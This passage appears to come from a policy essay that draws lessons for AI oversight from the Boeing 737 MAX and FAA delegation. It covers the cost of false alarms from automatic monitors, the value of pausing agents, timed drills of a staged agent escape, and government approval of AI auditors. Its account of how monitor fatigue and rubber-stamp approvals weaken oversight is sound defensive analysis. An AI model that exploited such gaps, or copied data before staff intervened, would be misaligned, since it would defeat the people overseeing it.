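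Automatic monitors reduce the amount staff have to read, but someone still has to judge the alarms. Suppose a monitor wrongly raised a severe alert for one message in 1,000, and staff used the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows them to show that an alarm is false. At July's traffic, they would face about 12 false alarms a day and spend six hours checking them. At one in 100, there would be nearly 120 a day, requiring almost 60 hours of work, and tired staff would probably start dismissing alarms without checking them properly.

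In one way, though, AI supervisors are much better off than pilots, because they can usually stop the system. A pilot who doesn't understand what is happening still has to keep the aircraft in the air, whereas a developer can set up its agents to stop unless a person allows them to continue. OpenAI's rule partly does this by making staff justify continuing rather than pausing. However, agents can do a lot in 30 minutes, and stopping them does not recover data they have already copied.

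Developers can also measure how quickly their staff intervene. A developer could stage a realistic escape at three in the morning, without warning the people on duty, and time how long they take to notice and stop it. This would improve on Boeing's simulator tests, which left out most of the alarms. The developer could then compare the result with the time its agents need, in a contained test, to do something irreversible. If the agents need 20 minutes and the staff take 40, the developer should not count human oversight as a safeguard against that harm.

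This lesson carries over in full. It also applies outside AI developers, because companies that use AI agents often rely on an employee to approve the agents' actions. An employee who approves 200 actions a day and has never had a reason to reject one may not be checking them at all.

### Taking decisions back from Boeing

The short argument from the MAX to AI concludes that someone outside the company should make the finding, which in aviation would naturally be the FAA. The 2020 Act went only part of the way towards this, limiting what the FAA could delegate but leaving the ODA programme in place.

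Congress mainly took back control over who serves in these units. Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform* lists direct FAA approval of unit members among the Act's requirements. The US Code lets the FAA authorise a company to appoint someone conditionally for up to 30 days while the agency considers the application. To qualify, the company needs systems that ensure its appointees' judgements are reliable.

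The company also needs a safety management system, a formal organisation-wide process for finding and controlling risks. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended this requirement to more kinds of aviation business. Such a system is probably the closest thing in aviation to an AI developer's safety framework, because each company works out its own. But the 2020 Act requires the FAA to approve manufacturers' systems, while an American AI developer can adopt its framework without anyone's approval.

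Congress also authorised more than $75 million over three years for the FAA to recruit and keep engineers, inspectors and other specialists. At $200,000 a year each, that would pay for about 125 people across the whole agency. Boeing's ODA alone has far more, so the FAA still could not make most findings itself, even if Congress told it to.

Since the Act, the FAA has reduced delegation in some areas and expanded it in others. It kept close control of the most important work on the MAX 7 but has let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates, although the expert panel found in 2024 that unit members still doubted their protection from retaliation. The FAA seems to be adjusting how much it delegates and to whom. That is sensible, but it depends on the FAA being able to judge when Boeing's staff are doing the work well.

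Government findings also have weaknesses. FAA managers overruled their specialists on the MAX's rudder cable, and the House Transportation Committee describes a similar dispute over lightning protection on the 787. In the FAA's draft survey, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much, and many believed senior leaders cared too much about what the industry wanted. Moving a finding to the FAA helps only if the agency's experts can decide it on the evidence.

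The idea of returning findings to the state is misleading when applied to AI, because the state never made them. The FAA could reclaim work from Boeing because it had Part 25 to apply and engineers who had once done that work themselves. If Congress told CAISI to decide whether each frontier model was safe, its staff would have no comparable standard to apply. They would probably have to borrow thresholds and tests from the developers, and the result could be self-assessment formally approved by the government.

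Even without a standard, government testers can do valuable work by showing that a developer is wrong, as CAISI's staff did with ChatGPT Agent. But a government needs more than the ability to find flaws before it can certify that a model is safe.

The FAA's power to approve individual unit members would be easier to copy for AI than its power to make findings. A regulator would have to judge who is competent and independent, which is difficult, but it wouldn't need a theory of what makes a model dangerous. No American agency can currently reject the person who decides that an AI model is safe to release, as the FAA can reject a particular Boeing engineer for judging a flight-control system. California's planned criteria for AI auditors are a step toward such a power.
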